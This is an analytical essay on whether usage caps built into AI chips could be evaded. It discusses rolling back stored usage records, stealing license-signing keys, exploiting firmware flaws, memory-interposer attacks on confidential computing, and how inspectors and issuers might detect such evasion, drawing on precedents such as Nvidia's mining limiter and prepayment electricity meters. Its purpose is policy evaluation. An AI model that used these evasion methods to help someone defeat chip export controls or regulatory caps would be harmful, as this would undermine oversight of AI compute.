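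Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a government. That argument is about attacks inside the silicon, where the features are a few billionths of a meter across. It is weaker for a record stored in ordinary flash outside the processor, which is much easier to reach.

There is also some evidence that people will modify AI hardware in bulk when it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. The workers did not have to defeat a usage cap, so we can learn little from the reports about how hard that would be. But the reports do show that a large operation is possible even when each board has to be handled separately.

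### Who would attack a cap?

In the CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers use "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism, including a company avoiding regulation. They distinguish three contexts by how much the adversary is willing to spend and how much it fears discovery. The table uses their definitions, as O'Gara and colleagues quote them, and adds an invented example of each context.

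| Context | Spending on attacks | Attitude to discovery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very keen to avoid it | A cloud company under its own country's rules |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Still wants to avoid it | A government that has signed an AI treaty |
| Openly adversarial | Very significant | Indifferent | A buyer of smuggled chips in a country under export controls |

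The iPhone 5c case does not fit neatly into any of these contexts. As in the openly adversarial context, the FBI had no need to hide its attempt to open the phone, but the attack that Skorobogatov later demonstrated cost very little.

The FBI also had only one phone with the data it wanted. Skorobogatov warned that removing the flash chip could damage both the chip and the main board. He worked out his methods on broken phones before using them on the two that fully worked. The owner of a data center with capped chips has an advantage over the FBI here, because it has thousands of identical chips and can ruin some while learning.

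Petrie's off-switch paper aims mainly to resist a secret project outside government that has perhaps $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, and wants to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. That budget is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. If each chip costs, say, $30,000, that leaves $70,000 per chip for buildings, power, staff and getting past the cap. The paper's more ambitious goal is to resist a government that attacks openly, which might know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography and might have helped design or make the chips.

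Evaders have money on this scale. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. These figures show how much buyers will spend to get chips, but not to unlock them.

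### How much does the iPhone's later record prove?

Supporters of on-chip limits often cite Apple's later phones as a precedent. The first CNAS report notes that iPhone hardware already keeps out unauthorized apps. The second calls the Secure Enclave, the part of newer iPhones that protects the passcode, "highly reliable".

Rohlf agrees that the Secure Enclave has largely held up in recent years but doubts that we can learn much about AI chips from this. Jailbreaking a phone does far less harm than evading an export control. Rohlf expects evaders to invest much more than jailbreakers do, and to find and use whatever flaws exist. The mechanism would therefore have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

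Police forces, as well as jailbreakers, want to get into iPhones, and the company that opened the San Bernardino phone had been working on the problem for many months. Apple's security has therefore faced more serious opponents than Rohlf's comparison suggests. But opening one phone for a criminal investigation is worth much less than using billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, so Rohlf's main point still holds.

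Both CNAS reports acknowledge that companies do not usually design commercial versions of these protections to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and that the protections need strengthening first. Ansari makes the same point about the H100. Its current security features are meant for cloud computing, where several customers share a machine, and in RAND's words they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

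It is still disputed whether the strengthening would be enough. Attackers' tools are improving, and according to O'Gara and colleagues, the electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and the ion beams that can alter them are getting cheaper. But chips are also becoming more complex, which makes it harder to find the right circuit to attack.

Rohlf's objection is strongest in the openly adversarial context. The export controls Rohlf discusses target China, whose government could pay for a long research effort and would not need to hide it. A cloud company bound by its own country's rules would gain much less from such an effort and risk much more. The iPhone's record is therefore better evidence for a cap on that company's chips than for a cap on smuggled ones.

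The precedent is also little help in judging a usage cap that stores its record in ordinary flash memory. Such a cap would resemble the iPhone 5c, regardless of later models' reputation.

### What the license issuer could find out

Only the iPhone 5c itself counted wrong passcode guesses, and a restore erased all trace of them from the phone. An AI chip owner who needs licenses, however, must get them from an issuer, which can keep its own record of which chip received which license and when, and the owner can't roll back that record.

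A drop in license requests could reveal a rollback. A chip that runs all year on 6.8-day licenses should need about 54 licenses, and an owner who keeps reusing one doesn't need to request more. But requests also stop when a chip breaks down, sits idle or goes into storage. The ledger looks the same in all these cases, so the issuer needs some other sign that the chip is running.

Electricity use is one possibility. At 350 watts each, the rating of one version of the H100 card, 10,000 chips draw 3.5 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection of large computing facilities. Such monitoring cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, but this hardly matters for a cap on clock cycles, because any kind of work uses up the license. If the ledger accounts for three months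 of running and the power bill is consistent with twelve, the issuer has a reason to investigate. Ansari cautions that no published study has measured how often power monitoring gives false alarms in detecting AI training.

A careful owner could keep the ledger looking normal. Suppose the regulator allows a company to use its chips half the time. The company could request licenses for exactly that much use, then use rollback to run the chips the other half. Every entry in the ledger would be correct, and only the power bill or an inspection could reveal the extra work.

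For a smuggled chip that never connects to a network, the ledger ends with the last license the issuer supplied. It shows the most work the chip was licensed to do, but not how much it did. The issuer may not even know which building's power use to check.

#### Asking the chip

The issuer could also demand attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own state. Petrie's firmware paper recommends attestation to prevent stockpiling of licenses. The issuer would ask for proof that the chip had used its earlier licenses before supplying more.

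The same statements could expose some rollbacks. Suppose the issuer has supplied licenses up to number 40, and the chip reports that it last used number 31. The owner has either saved nine licenses or set the record back, and the issuer can refuse to supply number 41 without knowing which. If the chip had reported number 35 a month earlier, the issuer would have good evidence of a rollback or a fault, because saving licenses cannot lower the number.

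But a statement describes the record only at the moment the chip signs it. If the record shows the expected number at every check, the issuer cannot tell from the statements whether it showed an older number in between. More frequent or unpredictable checks would make such a rollback harder to hide, but they require a connection. A disconnected chip sends no statements, and from their absence alone the issuer cannot tell whether the chip is disconnected, broken or switched off.

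A chip with protected memory could report a number that the owner cannot set back, but it could also keep its license count in that memory, which would already prevent rollback. Attestation is therefore least informative about chips whose only record is in ordinary flash, and those chips most need checking.

The issuer also has to trust the hardware that signs the statement. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post about using protected areas of processors to check compliance with AI agreements, names hardware auditability as the biggest problem. Outsiders need a way to confirm that a chip works as its maker describes.

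#### Sending an inspector

Petrie suggests unannounced inspections to check that chips are where they should be and that nobody has tampered with them. If inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them.

An inspector who read a chip's usage record might not detect a rollback, because the restored record is a genuine earlier one. The evidence would have to be physical, such as a broken seal or signs of work on the board. Petrie proposes tamper-evident packaging for future chips, which would make such signs easier to see. Without it, restoring a record might leave no physical evidence.

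If the signs are visible, inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has altered a fraction *q* of the chips, and an inspector examines *s* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − q)^s.

If 500 of 10,000 chips have been altered, examining a random sample of 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten have been altered, the chance falls to about 6 percent. Sampling therefore suits a cap intended to stop large training projects, because it is likely to catch large-scale evasion even though it would usually miss a few altered chips.

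An inspection shows only what is in the building that day. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A later visit could have found the chips missing, but by then they were out of the inspectors' reach.

Frequent visits also take a lot of labor. Ansari rates physical inspection as already deployable but notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed it do not yet consider its highest levels feasible.

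Location checks could help inspectors decide where to go. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, favors combining location checks with inspections that follow up on leads. It finds that location checks would impose costs on smugglers but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A location check can show that a chip has moved or stopped responding, but not whether somebody has set back the count that a usage cap relies on.

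### Deterrence and tamper evidence

The chance of getting caught matters only to someone who would suffer for it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about verifying AI agreements, uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay when

p × C > G,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught, and *G* is the expected gain. Anyone willing to attack openly can keep trying until something works. A covert cheater has to stay hidden every time.

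Repeated restores therefore carry a risk that the phone's attacker did not face. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each restore had a separate 1 percent chance of exposing the owner. After 54 restores, a year's worth for one chip, the chance of exposure would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 percent.

For ten chips, it would be more than 99 percent. The actual risk could be much higher or lower, and an owner whose method leaves no trace could use it indefinitely without increasing the risk.

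Ansari's case for tamper-evident hardware relies on this kind of deterrence. Ansari sorts attackers into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and nation-states. Companies would mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak checks on firmware or licenses. Well-funded groups could also carry out some physical attacks. Nation-states have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. A designer who insisted on tamper-proof hardware would have to stop all three.

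Ansari sets a lower standard. Evasion should cost companies and private groups more than compliance does, and an attack by a government should leave evidence that somebody can find later by inspecting the chips, cutting samples open or noticing inconsistencies in a registry of chip owners.

The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari compares a chip registry to those accounts, and an issuer's ledger of licenses could serve a similar purpose. The agency cannot switch off a country's reactors, and it inspects states with their consent.

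CNAS thinks making chips tamper-evident is relatively feasible and could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. It treats this as an intermediate step toward full tamper-proofing in later generations of chips, which would make inspections less necessary.

Tamper evidence makes sense when the parties may cheat but want to appear to comply, as governments might under a treaty. It does much less for smuggled chips. It works against storage rollback only if the tamper-evident part includes the memory that holds the record and the wires leading to it. A seal around the processor would not show that somebody had restored old data to a flash chip elsewhere on the board.

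### Other ways past a cap

The record of use is only one of the parts that a cap depends on. Petrie's two papers also name:

- flaws in the firmware
- the device ID that ties a license to one chip
- the meter
- the check that compares the meter with the allowance
- the step that halts the chip
- the private keys that sign licenses and firmware
- the design and manufacture of the chip itself

Skorobogatov attacked the iPhone 5c's flash memory rather than its signed software or secret key. An attacker facing a usage cap would also look for the easiest way past it, which might not involve the stored count.

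The cheapest way to get around the caps on a large number of chips is probably one that works on all of them at once. Anyone who stole the license-signing key could produce unlimited valid licenses without touching a chip's storage. Petrie suggests shared approval of licenses, and also different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not unlock them all. A firmware flaw could affect almost as many chips. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip that has not moved to a later version.

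Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from governments, because a weakness inserted during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

Solving the rollback problem does not make a cap secure, because a chip that counts licenses in fuses can still have a weak meter or an unreliable halting step. A cap that is open to rollback might also fail for another reason first. The thousands of independent blocks in Petrie's off-switch design are meant to reduce the risk of such failures.

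Evaders may also be able to avoid capped chips altogether. The FBI wanted the data on one particular phone, while an AI developer can use any chips that are fast enough. Rohlf argues that unless every chip covered by the export controls has the mechanism, evaders will get the computing power they need in whatever way is easiest. O'Gara and colleagues note that manufacturers are already producing growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms. A developer could also rent time on licensed chips in another country, where the data center's owner would obtain the licenses. While those options remain open, they may be cheaper than rolling back 10,000 chips every week.

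## How have other usage limits in hardware held up?

Nobody has yet deployed a usage cap on an AI chip, but companies have long sold hardware that limits what its holder can do. Anderson (2020) gives James Watt as an early example in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook. Watt licensed his steam engine patents using a sealed counter that recorded an engine's revolutions, and his inspectors read it to calculate royalties.

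The table covers four modern systems. Confidential computing isn't a usage limit, but it relies on attestation, which a regulator might use to check a capped chip.

| System | What it restricts | Who wanted to get past it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Speed of one kind of work on gaming cards | Cryptocurrency miners | Nvidia lifted it by mistake within weeks, and mining software undid it on most cards in 14 months |
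| Intel On Demand | Features of server processors | Customers who had not paid for them | Intel stopped supporting the project in 2025 |
| Prepayment meters | Electricity | Households and illegal sellers | Still in wide use, but large-scale fraud moved to the systems that issue tokens |
| Confidential computing | A server operator's access to customers' data | Operators of the servers | Researchers forged attestations using cheap equipment |

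### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. Mining Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, meant repeating a calculation called a hash as fast as possible. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the drivers for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. Nvidia would also sell a separate line of products for miners. It later applied the limit to newly made cards of three faster models, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

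The RTX 3060's mining limit first lapsed about three weeks after the card went on sale on February 25, when Nvidia released a developer driver that let it mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that Nvidia withdrew the driver, explaining that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development". A later driver restored the limit, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but Nvidia could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Firmware rollback exploits the same kind of weakness, a genuine release from the manufacturer that lacks the restriction.

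Mining software then undid the limit without Nvidia's help. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, reached 70 percent of full speed in August 2021. In May 2022 it reached 100 percent on all but two of the limited models. Those two had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash soon got them to 90 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

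NiceHash had to work out each unlock only once, and any miner could then install the software. The cost per card in the formula for the cost of evading a cap was therefore close to zero. A miner whose card had been running at half speed could double its output.

Nvidia itself removed the limiter in an October 2022 driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then Ethereum had stopped using mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that one card went from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second in a test on a related currency. Even the higher rate was nowhere near profitable. TechPowerUp suggested that Nvidia wanted to sell old stock to miners, but PC Gamer thought this made little sense because mining had paid so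 badly for much of the year.

Stored counters probably played no part in the mining limit or its failure. The limit applied to speed, which the system could judge from the work in progress, so it did not need to record past use and miners had nothing to roll back. The part that failed was either the detection of mining or the slowdown that followed.

A usage cap also has to measure work and restrict it. If it limited only certain activities, as RAND's proposal allows, an owner could try to disguise restricted work as something else. Petrie's meter counts every clock cycle, so disguising the work would not help. The mining limiter's history is a reason to prefer Petrie's meter, even though it is cruder and counts harmless work against the cap too.

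### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand, which RAND cited as a precedent for licensing AI chips, let customers pay to activate features already built into some Xeon server processors. According to TechSpot, these features included accelerators for moving and analyzing data, and SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. Intel presented the program as a way to pay for capabilities only when they were needed.

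Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand on November 10, 2025, and no longer plans to support it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* notes that Intel had largely stopped discussing the program in recent years. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that On Demand covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon but not newer ones, and suggests that Intel dropped the program because customers disliked it.

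This is evidence about demand, not security, because a licensing scheme can fail commercially whether or not anyone has broken it. On Demand does show that a major chip maker could build license activation into server processors and sell it, which makes RAND's proposal more technically plausible.

Permanently activating a feature with a license is also easier than capping its use, because the customer gains nothing by restoring an older record that shows fewer features. With a cap, the customer does gain, since older records show more allowance left.

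Intel stopped supporting On Demand, and Nvidia removed its limiter once mining was no longer profitable. Both companies had adopted their restrictions voluntarily and could drop them when they stopped being useful. A manufacturer could not drop a cap required by law, but it might still have little commercial reason to find and fix the cap's weaknesses.

### Prepayment electricity meters

A prepayment meter is much closer to a licensed usage cap. The customer buys a token, often a 20-digit number, and enters it into the meter, which supplies the purchased amount of electricity and then cuts off the power. Many of these meters have no connection to the power company, so they have to check each token on their own. Anderson worked on the design for a program to bring electricity to three million South African households. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used the resulting standard.

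The issuer encrypts each token with a key that belongs to one meter, so the token won't work in a neighbor's. In the early systems, a local vending machine derived that key from the meter's ID number and a master key,

K_meter = E(K_vend, ID),

where E is an encryption function. The machine could therefore serve every meter in the neighborhood while storing only one secret. Each token also contains a serial number or a random number, which lets the meter refuse the same token a second time. Petrie's licenses for AI chips follow the same plan, with a chip ID and a license number.

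One make of meter checked that tokens were genuine but stored only the serial number of the last one entered, so a customer could keep recharging it indefinitely by alternating between two used tokens.

Petrie's rule for AI chips, which accepts only a license number higher than the last, would have stopped this trick. But it would not have suited electricity customers, who hoard tokens and use them out of order, as Anderson notes in the earlier edition of the chapter (2008).

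#### Faults that gave free credit

The most expensive failure involved the supply voltage rather than tokens. Young people in Soweto noticed that one make of meter went to maximum credit when the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts, and they began causing such drops deliberately. The manufacturer had to remove 100,000 meters and replace their built-in software, and it almost went out of business. Another make gave unlimited credit if a customer destroyed part of its circuitry.

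These meters granted credit when a fault occurred. An AI chip would have the same flaw if it read an erased usage total as zero work done, or if a power disturbance left it with a full allowance. The South African manufacturer missed its fault because nobody had specified a low-voltage test. The environmental standards came from developed countries, where the power supply was steadier. Anderson concludes that such systems need long field trials, which on-chip usage caps have not had.

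The meters also had a date counter that would roll over in 2024. Their tokens had room for only 66 bits of data, and 2024 seemed far away when the designers chose the date field in the early 1990s. Anderson later expected utilities to spend hundreds of millions giving every customer a special token to change the meter's key and reset the date. A designer who gives an AI chip a fixed number of fuses similarly assumes they won't run out while the chip is in use, although a chip has a shorter working life than a meter.

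#### Where the fraud moved

A household can bypass its own meter with a wire, and power companies tolerate some of this. Anderson argues that most people won't cheat unless someone makes it seem easy and safe, so the designers mainly wanted to stop anyone from producing tokens in bulk.

Criminals got around this by stealing vending machines. Meters accepted the tokens they sold as valid, and stopping a "ghost vendor" generally meant changing the keys in all the local meters. Designers responded by adding a credit balance to the security chip in each vending machine. The balance fell with every sale and rose again only when the operator banked the cash, which in effect put a usage cap on the machines that issued the licenses.

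Utilities then replaced many of these machines with online sales points, which get their tokens from a central server. A thief could no longer get the keys by stealing a shop's vending machine, but the central system became a more valuable target. In December 2024 Eskom, South Africa's state power company, disclosed a breach of its online vending system. Eskom (2025) reports that the system was used to produce fraudulent tokens, blames weaknesses in physical and computer security, and says it suspended employees implicated in the investigation.

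According to BusinessTech's *Eskom reins in huge prepaid electricity blunder* (2025), criminals inside Eskom had issued billions of rand worth of tokens in bulk. Eskom estimated that electricity theft had cost it about 23 billion rand in one financial year, but that figure also includes bypassed meters. According to Burger (2026), Eskom reported no new issues with the breach in January 2026.

For AI chips, this history complicates the case for designs with no stored count, because they need an issuer that is always online and signing. Eskom had a similar central issuer, and its meters could not detect the fraud because the fraudulent tokens were correctly made. Splitting signing power among several regulators, as Petrie suggests, would make it harder for one corrupt employee to issue licenses, but it would not help if all the regulators relied on the same flawed system.

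Power companies also look for theft by comparing the electricity supplied to a group of about 30 houses with the tokens those houses bought. The comparison is unreliable, because customers save up tokens and meter readers lie about when they took a reading. Anderson considers it useful mainly as a source of leads for investigators. An issuer that compared a data center's power use with its licenses would face a similar problem if the owner stockpiled licenses.

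### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing lets customers run programs on a cloud company's servers without letting the company read or change their data. It uses trusted execution environments, and the server uses attestation to prove that the protection is active.

In fall 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. About a month later, TEE.fail extended the results to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to attest that they are genuine, from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could use those keys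 to sign false attestations.

They also ran work on a graphics processor with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check, by using a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. This shows that a valid signature is not enough if the verifier cannot tell which machine it describes. They did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip, so the result does not show that anyone can forge an accelerator's signature.

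The Battering RAM device was cheaper still, at about $50 according to SecurityWeek, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university where some of them work, warns that someone with access to a server's motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. That is a problem for schemes that rely on inspectors finding signs of tampering.

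#### What the vendors promise

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings but say their products are not meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) explains that the affected memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. It added that an extra protection in some newer processors could help against Battering RAM, and it kept the same position after the third attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

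Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to resist. Whether the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. A bank that fears malicious software but trusts its cloud provider to guard the building still gets useful protection, while a regulator who distrusts the data center's owner does not, because the owner can open any server. Physical attacks by the owner are the main threat to a usage cap, and the vendors exclude them.

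Nvidia's stated aims are broader. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper from two months before TEE.fail, lists "basic physical attacks" and "data rollback and replay attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing covers. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia also aims to stop devices attached to a server's memory connections from leaking data. But it leaves the protection of the server's own memory to the processor makers, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on that memory.

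The rollback protection that the white paper describes also covers only messages between the processor and the graphics chip. Both count these messages, so an old one fails if somebody sends it again. The keys for this traffic disappear whenever the graphics chip resets. This protects messages between the two, but it doesn't give the graphics chip a record of use that survives a power cut.

Nvidia's confidential mode would pose another problem for RAND's proposed meter, which builds on the chip's existing performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns these counters off in this mode because they could reveal what a customer is running. A manufacturer would have to keep the counters on for the meter but hide their readings from everyone else.

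#### Why servers lost their replay protection

Intel's earlier trusted execution environments, on PC processors, protected memory against replay. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection in the server versions as it raised the amount of encrypted memory about 2,000-fold, from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Checking that every block is the latest version adds a lot of overhead at that size.

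A usage cap has far less data to protect. Its license number and remaining allowance fit in a few dozen bytes, which a chip could keep inside the processor, away from the memory that these attacks reached. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that a small counter stored there would fail, but stronger evidence against relying on a server's general-purpose protections to keep the count or report it accurately.

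Since the disclosure, some services that depend on attestation have begun checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors in buildings they trust. A regulator could do the same with licensed data centers, but not with smuggled chips.

### Which part fails first?

None of the failures described here was a storage rollback. In the two cases with large-scale evasion, attackers found a method that worked on many devices. Miners could all install the same software, and meters accepted whatever the vending system issued. Stolen attestation keys can also be used beyond one device. Chuang and colleagues needed physical access to obtain a key, but they could then use it to sign false statements on other machines. An attack that needs careful work on one device can therefore become easy to repeat if the device holds a secret that others trust.

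For AI chips, this suggests that the license issuer and the software that measures or restricts use deserve at least as much attention as the stored count. It does not show that the count is safe. Of the four systems, only the meters are known to have depended on a record of spent licenses, and that record failed in one make of meter. Most electricity customers also had no reason to try anything as elaborate as copying a memory chip, because they could bypass the meter with a wire.

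The sample is uneven in other ways. NiceHash advertised its success to attract miners, and academic researchers publish theirs, whereas a company evading export controls would keep quiet. Limits that hold also attract less attention than limits that fail. We therefore cannot use published cases to work out what proportion of hardware limits hold.

Success means different things for different hardware usage limits. Prepayment meters remain in use despite decades of fraud because a power company can make money as long as most customers pay. A usage cap on AI chips could also still work if a few chips were unlocked, but not if false licenses were available in bulk.

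How long each limit lasted is the hardest result to apply to AI chips. Nvidia's limiter held for at most 14 months on most cards, against software developers who could buy the hardware in shops and profit openly from unlocking it. Capped AI chips would be more expensive to experiment on, and their meters could run in signed firmware. But their owners might have government funding, and four cases are too few to show which difference would matter more.
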